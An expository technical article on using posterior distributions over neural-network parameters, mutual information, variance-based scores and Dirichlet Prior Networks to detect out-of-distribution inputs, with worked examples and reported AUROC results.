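# Epistemic and distributional uncertainty from the posterior over model parameters, for out-of-distribution detection

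## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and the posterior over parameters

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model differs from the data the model was trained on. For example, a program that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses may receive a photograph of an airplane. It has no output for "none of these", so it returns probabilities for cat, dog and horse that add up to 1, and sometimes one of these probabilities is close to 1.

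One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over parameter settings instead of the single setting of an ordinary network. The distribution gives more weight to settings that account well for the training data. Each setting makes its own prediction for a new input, and a wide spread among the predictions suggests that the input is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces this treatment of neural networks to David MacKay and Radford Neal in the 1990s.

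### The softmax classifier

A neural network for classification is a function with a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. For an input x it computes one real number per class, the logit z_k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y = k | x, θ) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A vector of class probabilities for one input is called a predictive categorical, written μ. With three classes, the possible values of μ form a triangle called the probability simplex. Each corner is a prediction that puts all the probability on one class, and the centre is the prediction that gives each class one third. With more classes, the simplex has more dimensions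 but the same structure.

Entropy summarises how undecided a prediction is:

H(μ) = −Σ_k μ_k log μ_k

With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 at each corner of the triangle and log 3, about 1.10, at the centre. The prediction above has entropy 0.83, and an even split between cat and dog has 0.69. An obvious way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to flag those with high entropy. An even simpler way is to flag those whose largest class probability is low.

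Both depend on the network giving uncertain outputs on unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary training does not require this. Training adjusts θ to make the correct labels of the training examples probable. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, write the underlying objective as an average, over the distribution p(x) of training inputs, of the gap between the true label probabilities and the network's. Each input therefore counts in proportion to p(x), and where p(x) is zero, the output can take any value without changing the loss. The uncertainty there is, in their phrase, "not being controlled for", unless the training set is extended to include unfamiliar inputs.

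The outputs in those places depend on how the architecture and the optimiser happen to extend the learned function. The shape of this extension is known for one very common family, networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied these networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number, it eventually enters one region and stays there. The logits then change linearly with the multiplier, the gaps between them grow, and the softmax output approaches a corner of the simplex. (Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by five already raises the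 probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.993.) The theorem holds for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region.

Hein and his co-authors also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data, so the softmax alone does not cause high confidence there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers another solution, proving that a suitably built extra class absorbs the confidence that would otherwise go to the real ones.

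However, the theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded, so a simpler explanation matters more for images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to separate cars from trucks. Nothing in its training encourages it to learn features that distinguish dogs from both. If a dog happens to have some of the features the classifier uses to identify trucks, the classifier confidently labels it a truck.

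### What counts as unfamiliar

Informally, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from where the training data came from. There is no universal mathematical definition, and D'Angelo and Henning stress that nobody can derive a guarantee of detection without one. Their working definition counts an input as OOD if it is unlikely under p(x) or lies outside its support (the region where p(x) is above zero). All other inputs are in-distribution.

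Even this definition is open to dispute. A photograph of a very rare breed of dog may be unlikely under p(x) and yet come from the same source as the training set. Li and colleagues assign such cases to anomaly or outlier detection, since a rare draw is no evidence that the distribution has changed. Neighbouring fields use different definitions. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe novelty detection as the case with a single normal class. Open-set recognition typically withholds some classes during training and includes them in the test. These fields all drop the closed-set assumption, on which test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

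Two kinds of change matter most here. Semantic shift brings in new classes, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, for which no available label is right. Covariate shift changes the conditions but leaves the labels valid. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Because a car at night is still a car, many researchers want the classifier to label it correctly and the detector not to flag it. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detection with ensembles, follows this convention and counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution. Under D'Angelo and Henning's definition, the same night scene may well be OOD. Readers therefore need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret its detection results.

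Detection also varies in difficulty between near-OOD inputs, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs, which do not. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD inputs belong to a new class but appear in familiar conditions, while far-OOD inputs also differ greatly in appearance. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), list common dataset pairs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 photographs are near-OOD and MNIST handwritten digits are far-OOD.

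A detector gives each input a score, and a threshold on the score turns it into a decision. Researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags by mistake, as the threshold varies. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. For example, if the score is entropy, three familiar images might score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and two unfamiliar ones 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

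Real values cover most of that range. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits, tested it on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and obtained 0.97 with entropy as the score. Some of the clothing still had very low entropy, and some badly formed digits had high entropy. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a detector could pick out dogs by measuring how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training classes. The detector reached 0.537, because the network had learned almost nothing that separates a dog from a cat.

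### A distribution over parameters

Many different parameter settings can fit the same training set, and ordinary training returns one of them. The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over settings chosen before seeing any data. For neural networks this is usually a bell curve centred on zero for every parameter. The likelihood p(D|θ) is the probability that setting θ gives to the observed labels in the training data D; for independent examples it is the product of the probabilities of the individual correct labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

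p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

In a simple example, the parameters have only two possible settings, A and B, each with a prior probability of one half. On three training images, A assigns the correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, with a product of 0.648, and B assigns 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, with a product of 0.21. The denominator p(D) is the average of the two products, 0.429. The posterior probability of A is then 0.324 / 0.429, about 0.76. B fits less well but still has a posterior probability of about 0.24, so its predictions still count.

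With a real network, the denominator becomes an integral over all possible parameter values. Neither the integral nor the posterior has a closed formula, because the logits depend on the parameters through many nonlinear layers. Brute force is also infeasible. ResNet-18, a modest image network, has about 11 million parameters, and trying just ten values for each would take ten to the power of 11 million evaluations. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for sampling methods, name this high dimension as the key obstacle. They add that the posterior is highly multimodal, with many separate peaks. Part of the reason is that swapping two units of a layer together with their connections changes θ without changing the function.

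Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with something cheaper, and four of them recur in the literature on OOD detection.

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through parameter space under simulated mechanics, with the slope of the log posterior as the force, so that in the long run it visits each region as often as the posterior prescribes.
- The Laplace approximation takes one trained network and puts a Gaussian distribution around its parameters, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss curves there.
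- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random part of the network's units at each of several prediction passes and treats the passes as samples.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts, which stand in for samples from the posterior.

These methods vary in how closely they approximate the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs only the numerator of Bayes' rule and converges to the exact posterior as the run length goes to infinity, so researchers use long runs of it as a reference for the other methods. The Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo dropout stay near one peak of the posterior. Deep ensembles cover several peaks, but Sommer and Rügamer note that they are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

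Computing time used to determine the choice of method, but that is changing. According to Sommer and Rügamer, sampling once took 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training, but given a good starting point, it now adds only about as much time as the training itself takes. Typical applications are still limited to networks with millions of parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use have.

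### Data uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons. Data uncertainty, often called aleatoric uncertainty, remains even when the true label probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two examples. Someone about to flip a coin is unsure whether it will land heads or tails, and studying past flips will not help. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary.

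Image classifiers face both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A photograph can be so blurred that it fits a cat and a dog equally well, and this aleatoric uncertainty remains however many training images are added. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a training set of a hundred dogs and a single cat. A network trained on it fails on many clear photographs of cats, and adding more cats to the training set fixes the problem.

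The boundary between epistemic and irreducible uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when only one feature is measured but separate cleanly when a second is added, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly call the split a modelling convention. The posterior over parameters also covers only part of epistemic uncertainty, because it gives the relative probability of parameter settings within one architecture but doesn't show whether any of them is close to the truth.

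The distinction matters for OOD detection because the entropy of a single output mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. The blurred photograph and the airplane can produce the same even split between cat and dog, though only the airplane is out of distribution. A posterior over parameters can help distinguish them. On the blurred photograph, every plausible parameter setting should return roughly the same even split. On the airplane, one setting may put nearly all its probability on "cat" and another on "dog", so that only their average is even. The mutual information score is the usual measure of this disagreement. Some authors also treat the mismatch between an input and the training data as a separate, distributional uncertainty.

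Bayesian OOD detection assumes that this pattern is general. D'Angelo and Henning state explicitly that the models that are plausible under the posterior must agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree on OOD ones. We have good reason to expect the agreement, at least with plenty of data, because every plausible parameter setting must give the training labels high probability. The disagreement is less certain. Away from the data, no labels constrain the settings, so they can differ, but whether they do differ on the airplane depends on which functions the architecture can express and how the prior weights them.

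## How a posterior over parameters becomes a spread of predictions at one input

### From sampled networks to points on the simplex

Each parameter setting θ drawn from the posterior p(θ|D) gives a network that maps the input x to one predictive categorical distribution μ. Different draws usually give somewhat different μ for the same x, so M draws produce M points on the probability simplex. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) treats these points as a sample from a distribution over predictions, p(μ|x,D), which the posterior and the network architecture determine implicitly.

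A classifier usually has to return a single set of probabilities. The Bayesian choice is the posterior predictive distribution, the average over all parameter settings:

p(y = k | x, D) = ∫ p(y = k | x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Like the posterior itself, this integral has no closed formula, so practitioners replace it with a Monte Carlo estimate, the plain average of the sampled predictions:

p(y = k | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y = k | x, θ_m), with each θ_m drawn from p(θ|D)

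With only two possible settings, A and B, the integral is a sum weighted by their posterior probabilities, which were 0.76 and 0.24 in the earlier example. On a clear photograph of a cat, A might predict (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) for cat, dog and horse, and B might predict (0.92, 0.04, 0.04). The weighted average is about (0.95, 0.025, 0.025). On a photograph of an airplane, A might predict (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and B might predict (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), which average to about (0.70, 0.25, 0.05).

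The same method works when the output is a single number, and the cloud of predictions then lies on a line. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) trained a Bayesian network to estimate the strength of a bright spot in small synthetic images. For each test image, they sampled 100 networks and took the standard deviation of the 100 estimates as the epistemic uncertainty. This uncertainty tended to be low for images similar to many in the training set, such as the empty images that made up half of it, and high for images with few similar training examples.

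Training fixes the posterior without using any test input, and the same M networks are used for every input, but each input has its own cloud of predictions. The width of the posterior therefore doesn't determine the width of the cloud. Two parameter settings that differ only in the order of their hidden units can be far apart in parameter space and still give the same prediction at every input. A small difference in parameters can also change the prediction a lot at some inputs and hardly at all at others. For example, a two-class model might have one parameter θ, a logit gap of θx, and a posterior that puts half its probability on θ = 0.1 and half on θ = −0.1. At x = 1 the two settings give the first class probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, while at x = 50 they give 0.993 and 0.007.

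### Three shapes, one average

For OOD detection the cloud should take a different shape on each of three kinds of input. Malinin and Gales describe them as follows.

- On a familiar and clear input, the points should sit close together near one corner of the simplex.
- On a familiar but ambiguous input, such as an image in a region where the classes overlap, they should sit close together near the middle.
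- On an unfamiliar input, they should scatter over the simplex.

Malinin and Gales point out that it is hard to choose a prior and an approximation to the posterior that produce these shapes for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

Even when the shapes do appear, averaging hides the difference between the last two, as it did for the blurred photograph and the airplane. Suppose three sampled networks predict (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) at one input, and all three predict (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) at another. The average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) at both inputs, so every score computed from the average alone, including its entropy and its largest probability, is the same for both. A detector that should flag only the first input needs a score computed from the individual predictions.

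### Splitting the entropy

The usual score compares two entropies. Write μ̄ for the average prediction and E for the average over the posterior. H(μ̄), the entropy of the average, serves as a measure of total uncertainty. E[H(μ)], the average of the individual entropies, serves as a measure of data uncertainty, because once θ is fixed the only uncertainty left in the prediction is about the label. The mutual information score is the difference:

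I = H(μ̄) − E[H(μ)]

A little algebra shows why it measures disagreement. Since μ̄_k is the average of μ_k, the sum Σ_k μ̄_k log μ̄_k equals E[Σ_k μ_k log μ̄_k]. Substituting this into the first entropy gives

I = E[Σ_k μ_k log(μ_k / μ̄_k)]

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of μ̄ from μ, which is the extra log loss from predicting μ̄ when the labels follow μ. It is zero if μ̄ and μ are equal and positive otherwise. Mutual information is therefore the average divergence of the whole collection's prediction from a sampled network's prediction, and it can also be read as an expected regret. It is zero only when all the sampled networks make the same prediction.

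For the three disagreeing networks, the average has entropy log 3, or 1.099 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Each network on its own has entropy

−0.9 log 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.095 + 0.300 = 0.394

after rounding, so the mutual information is 0.704. For the three networks that all predict (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the total is again 1.099, but so is the average entropy, and the mutual information is zero.

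This formula arose in active learning, where a program chooses which inputs a human should label next. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues wanted to find the input whose label would, on average, most reduce the entropy of the posterior over parameters. Calculating that reduction directly takes a lot of computation, because it requires entropies in a space with as many dimensions as there are parameters, and a new posterior for each candidate input and each label it might receive. But the expected reduction is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is symmetric, so it can be computed from the outputs as the difference of entropies above, using only the current posterior. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) and applied it to Gaussian process classifiers,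 which are Bayesian models but not neural networks.

The three disagreeing networks illustrate this symmetry. If they have equal posterior probability and the label turns out to be "cat", Bayes' rule multiplies each network's probability by the probability it assigned to "cat" and normalizes, which gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The entropy of the posterior over networks drops from 1.099 to 0.394, and either of the other two labels would produce the same drop. This reduction of 0.704 matches the value already obtained from the outputs. When all three networks predict (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), no label favours any of them, so the posterior does not change.

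Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, credit Yarin Gal, among others, with popularising the score in deep learning. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) also split uncertainty explicitly into epistemic and aleatoric parts in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. Their models predict numbers instead of classes, and an additional random input lets each network represent complicated noise. In one test, they drew 750 training inputs, mostly from the centre and edges of the range, and made the amount of noise vary with the input. Mutual information was highest where training inputs were scarce. Total entropy did not identify those regions because it also responded to the noise.

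That result is encouraging for OOD detection, but another of their results is less so. In a simulated two-dimensional system with 7,500 recorded transitions, the data were scarcest in one corner, but the mutual information peaked in a different one, where the system could jump abruptly back to the start. Depeweg and colleagues explain that such behaviour takes more data to learn. Disagreement between sampled models depends both on how rare similar inputs were in training and on how hard the function is to learn at that input, but only rarity bears on whether the input is out of distribution.

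The number of samples also limits the score. With M equally weighted networks, mutual information cannot exceed log M, because that is the total uncertainty about which network is right. Five networks can therefore score at most 1.61 nats, even on a problem with 100 classes, where total entropy can reach 4.61 nats. Small samples also make the estimate too low on average, because the entropy of the averaged prediction tends to be lower with few networks than with the full posterior, while the average entropy is unbiased. With a single network, the score is always zero. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the compute needed for training typically limits deep ensembles to between five and ten members, so they miss less probable predictions, which affects the epistemic estimate most.

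### Disagreement is not the same as ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, which would remain even with infinitely many samples. They check whether mutual information has the properties they think a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have. One is that the measure should be highest when p(μ|x,D) is uniform over the simplex, which usually represents knowing nothing about the true label probabilities.

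Mutual information can be higher after possibilities have been ruled out. In a problem with two classes, a uniform distribution over the probability of the positive class has a mutual information of 0.28 bits (using base-2 logarithms). Two equally plausible models, one certain that the label is positive and the other certain that it is negative, give 1 bit, the maximum. Yet someone who considers only those two models possible has ruled out every probability in between, and so arguably knows more.

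The same thing happens with three classes. Under a uniform distribution over the triangle, which represents complete ignorance, the average prediction is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the total entropy is 1.099 nats. The average entropy is 5/6, or 0.833, so the mutual information is 0.265, compared with 0.704 for the three disagreeing networks. Even a mild disagreement over two classes can give a higher mutual information than the uniform distribution does. If one network gives cat and dog probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and another reverses them, the mutual information is 0.270.

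Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures "divergence or conflict" more than ignorance. They accept that the mathematics is right, and the numbers make sense because mutual information counts only what we would learn from the next label. One label settles which of two models is correct when they are certain of opposite answers, but it reveals little about the true probabilities when every point of the simplex is equally plausible. Finding those probabilities would take many more labels.

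They also expect the measure to stay constant when a spread moves across the simplex without changing shape, but mutual information changes. With two classes, if the positive class's probability is spread uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.027 nats. Moving that spread to between 0.45 and 0.85 raises it to 0.030 nats, and the increase is larger when the spread moves closer to 0 or 1.

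However, one of their objections is wrong. Mutual information must increase when a distribution spreads out around an unchanged average, but they state that it need not. The entropy of the average stays the same, and because entropy is concave, spreading the predictions can only lower the average entropy. Their example does not keep the average fixed, because it compares two points at 0.45 and 0.95, whose average is 0.7, with a uniform distribution, whose average is 0.5.

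The data-uncertainty term has problems too. In the uniform case, it accounts for 0.833 of the 1.099 nats, about three quarters of the total, although the model has no information about how noisy the labels are. Wimmer and colleagues argue that any additive split will have this kind of problem. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, data uncertainty must then be zero, even where the labels are noisy.

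They trained a deep ensemble of ten networks and a Laplace approximation with ten samples on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, using between 1% and 100% of the training images. Extra images should not reduce data uncertainty, but in three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the estimate of it started high and fell as images were added. Part of what the estimate measured was therefore a lack of training data.

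Another experiment tested unfamiliar inputs by giving random polygons with three to five corners to networks that had learned to separate tall rectangles from wide ones. Total uncertainty rose under both methods. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was in mutual information, while with the deep ensemble the average entropy rose as well. A detector based on mutual information would therefore have captured most of the increase under the Laplace approximation but only part of it under the deep ensemble.

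The objection about ignorance matters less for detection than for measuring a model's knowledge. A detector only has to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, and even uniformly spread predictions score well above tightly clustered ones, which score near zero. However, familiar inputs on which the sampled networks sharply disagree can rank above unfamiliar inputs on which the predictions are spread more evenly.

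### Other measures of disagreement

Variance offers a different way to make the split. Depeweg and colleagues derived it alongside the entropy version from the law of total variance, by which the variance of an outcome is the variance of its mean across models plus the average variance within each model. For classification, the outcome can be whether the label is class k, coded as 1 or 0. The law then reads

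μ̄_k(1 − μ̄_k) = Var(μ_k) + E[μ_k(1 − μ_k)]

and the term Var(μ_k) is the epistemic part. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops measures of this kind, with one value per class. The variance stays constant when a spread moves without changing shape, which mutual information fails to do.

Another option is to compare the sampled networks with one another instead of with their average. Schweighofer and colleagues include this in a family of measures based on the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model. Because the true model is unknown, each measure substitutes something for it. Substituting the average prediction gives mutual information, and substituting each sampled network in turn gives the expected KL divergence between pairs of networks. This pairwise measure exceeds mutual information by the average divergence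 in the opposite direction, from μ̄ to μ. It also has no upper limit, because the KL divergence between two networks that are certain of different classes is infinite, whereas mutual information is always finite.

The table gives these measures for the three-class examples. The last column gives the sum of a per-class score explained below. Entropies, mutual information and divergences are in nats.

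| Distribution over predictions | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Summed variance | Pairwise divergence | Per-class sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All networks at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three networks, each giving 0.9 to a different class | 1.10 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.64 | 0.72 |
| Uniform over the simplex | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

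All four measures of disagreement separate the ambiguous input from the other two, and all four score the uniform spread much lower than the three conflicting networks. Switching from mutual information to variance or pairwise divergence therefore does not resolve the objection about ignorance. The differential entropy of p(μ|x,D), which Malinin and Gales recommend, does resolve it, because it is highest when the distribution is flat. But it requires a density over the simplex, such as a Dirichlet distribution, which a handful of sampled points does not provide.

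*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) introduces the per-class score in response to a weakness of variance. When the average probability of a class is μ̄_k, the variance of μ_k cannot exceed μ̄_k(1 − μ̄_k). A class with an average probability of 0.01 has a variance below 0.01 however strongly the networks disagree about it, so rare classes contribute very little to the sum.

To correct this, they approximate the entropy near μ̄ by a quadratic. The second derivative of −μ_k log μ_k is −1/μ_k, and the first-order terms disappear because deviations from an average cancel. What remains is

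E[H(μ)] ≈ H(μ̄) − Σ_k Var(μ_k) / (2μ̄_k)

so the mutual information is approximately the sum of the scores C_k = Var(μ_k) / (2μ̄_k). Dividing by the average probability restores the weight of rare classes. For the three disagreeing networks each class contributes 0.24, and the sum of 0.72 is close to the exact 0.70. The approximation deteriorates when the predictions for a rare class are very skewed, and Toure and Stephens supply a diagnostic for that. They also present it as an advantage over mutual information that their sum always grows when predictions spread out around a fixed average, but mutual information has this property too.

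The vector of per-class scores can show which classes the networks disagree about. In a test on retinal photographs, the model classified some eyes with the most severe grade of disease as healthy and others as the next grade down. These two kinds of error had nearly the same average mutual information (0.024 and 0.027 nats), but their per-class scores differed clearly.

The gains are modest for OOD detection. Toure and Stephens trained Bayesian networks on Fashion-MNIST clothing and tested them on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. They also trained networks to predict deaths in intensive care from patient records and used newborns as the unfamiliar group. The AUROCs below are averaged over five training runs.

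| Score | Clothing vs. characters | Intensive care vs. newborns |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the largest average probability | 0.665 | 0.688 |
| Summed variance | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.724 | 0.802 |
| Sum of per-class scores | 0.735 | 0.815 |

The sum's advantage over mutual information is about 0.01 in both tests, roughly the size of the variation between runs. Measuring disagreement in any form helped more, since mutual information beat the largest average probability by 0.06 in one test and 0.11 in the other. Single classes were worse detectors than the sum. On the clothing task, they ranged from 0.537 for ankle boots to 0.683 for bags, and we can't know in advance which class an unfamiliar input will disturb. One test had ten classes and the other had two. With 100 classes, dividing by small probabilities inflated the sum to between 1.17 and 1.89 times the mutual information,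 depending on how the posterior was approximated, but detection was not tested at that scale.

Schweighofer and colleagues found that measures of disagreement can also be worse than plain entropy at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on four image datasets, used the remaining datasets as unfamiliar inputs, and drew ten samples each from deep ensembles, a Laplace approximation and Monte Carlo dropout. On average, total uncertainty and average entropy detected unfamiliar images much better than the epistemic measures. They suggest this is because these datasets contain few ambiguous images. When almost every familiar image is clear, high entropy is already a sign of unfamiliarity, so subtracting the average entropy discards useful signal. Exceptions included dropout networks trained on Tiny ImageNet and tested on CIFAR images, where the epistemic measures did best.

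The sampling method can matter more than the formula used to measure uncertainty. When Toure and Stephens replaced their Bayesian network with a deep ensemble on the intensive-care task, the per-class sum, mutual information and summed variance scored 0.753, 0.752 and 0.750. These scores differed by at most 0.003, while changing the posterior approximation lowered the score for mutual information by 0.05.

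## Distributional uncertainty as a separate layer

In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, each parameter setting gives a single point on the simplex for an input, so the predictions spread out only because the settings differ. In 2018 Malinin and Gales proposed that each setting should instead give a distribution over the simplex, p(μ|x,θ), and they named a network that does so a Prior Network. A single trained network can then mark an input as unfamiliar by giving it a wide distribution, without comparing its predictions with those of another network.

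Malinin and Gales treat distributional uncertainty, which arises from a mismatch between the training and test distributions, as a separate source of uncertainty. Earlier methods mixed it with other sources. Some trained a network to give high-entropy predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so an unfamiliar airplane and a blurred photograph of a familiar object got the same output. Bayesian methods included it in the uncertainty about the parameters. Malinin and Gales call data uncertainty a "known-unknown", because the model can predict with confidence that the input is hard to classify, and distributional uncertainty an "unknown-unknown". High distributional uncertainty is a reason to collect training data from the new distribution.

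### Three factors and two orders of integration

The proposal adds one factor to the posterior predictive distribution:

p(y = k | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y = k | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dμ dθ

Each factor carries one kind of uncertainty.

- p(y = k | μ) is simply μ_k, the probability of class k once the label probabilities are fixed. It carries data uncertainty.
- p(μ | x, θ) gives the plausibility of each set of label probabilities for this input under one parameter setting. It carries distributional uncertainty.
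- p(θ | D) is the posterior over parameters. It carries epistemic uncertainty, which Malinin and Gales call model uncertainty.

Statisticians have long built models in layers like this. Malinin and Gales give the example of Latent Dirichlet Allocation, which models the topics in a collection of documents. Extra layers are usually meant to make a model more flexible, but here they are meant to provide more measures of uncertainty. Which measures one gets depends on the variable one integrates out first.

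Integrating over μ first gives, for each parameter setting, the average of its distribution:

∫ μ_k p(μ | x, θ) dμ = p(y = k | x, θ)

This leaves ∫ p(y = k | x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ, the ordinary Bayesian formula. Prior Networks are therefore consistent with the Bayesian treatment, but integrating in this order discards the spread within each setting. A setting that spreads its distribution evenly over the triangle and one that puts it all at the centre both contribute (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so only disagreement between settings can still reveal an unfamiliar input.

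Integrating over θ first keeps the spread:

p(μ | x, D) = ∫ p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The distribution over predictions is a mixture of the distributions from every parameter setting, each weighted by that setting's posterior probability. It should be concentrated for familiar inputs and dispersed for unfamiliar ones. An ordinary Bayesian network provides only samples from this distribution, while a Prior Network provides a density.

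The formula alone does not produce the desired shapes. The input x appears only in p(μ|x,θ) and the training data D only in p(θ|D), so information about which inputs are familiar can reach the prediction only through θ. Malinin and Gales accept that the parameters must therefore encode both the boundaries between classes and the boundary between the training region and everything else.

### The Dirichlet distribution

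To output a distribution over the simplex, a network needs a family of distributions with a few adjustable numbers. The usual choice is the Dirichlet, which has one positive parameter α_k per class:

Dir(μ | α) = [Γ(α0) / Π_k Γ(α_k)] Π_k μ_k^(α_k − 1), with α0 = Σ_k α_k

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The mean probability of class k is α_k / α0. The sum α0 is the precision, and for a given mean, a higher precision gives a sharper distribution. When all the parameters equal 1, the density is flat.

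The Dirichlet parameters behave like counts. If someone starts with a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior over the proportions of cats, dogs and horses in a population and then observes nine cats, Bayes' rule gives Dirichlet(10, 1, 1), because each observation adds one to the parameter of its class. Some authors therefore call α0 the number of pseudo-counts. For an image classifier this is only an analogy, since the network computes the parameters from the image rather than by counting labels.

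Ordinary classifier training leaves the precision of the Dirichlet undetermined, because the loss depends only on the class probabilities. If a network sets α_k = exp(z_k), the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give parameters of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to a precision of 11.1. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies the parameters by about 20 and raises the precision to 223, but the class probabilities stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Malinin and Gales therefore needed a different loss, which also uses outlier examples.

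The mutual information score and the differential entropy both have closed forms for a Dirichlet, so neither needs sampling. They use the digamma function ψ, the derivative of log Γ. The derivation starts from the split used for sampled networks, the entropy of the average minus the average entropy. The average is α_k / α0. For the average entropy, the factor μ_k in μ_k log μ_k raises one exponent of the density by 1, which leaves another Dirichlet with α_k + 1 in place of α_k. Since the mean of log μ_k under a Dirichlet is ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0), the result is

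E[μ_k log μ_k] = (α_k / α0) [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α0 + 1)]

and the mutual information is

I(y; μ) = −Σ_k (α_k / α0) [log(α_k / α0) − ψ(α_k + 1) + ψ(α0 + 1)]

The differential entropy is

h(μ) = Σ_k log Γ(α_k) − log Γ(α0) − Σ_k (α_k − 1) [ψ(α_k) − ψ(α0)]

The difference between two values of ψ at whole numbers is a short sum of fractions. For Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), the average entropy is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, the value given earlier for the uniform spread. The table shows both scores, in nats, for four Dirichlets.

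| Parameters | Mean | Precision | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 3 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| (34, 34, 34) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 102 | 0.010 | −3.45 |
| (100, 1, 1) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 102 | 0.008 | −7.25 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.3 | 0.844 | −13.02 |

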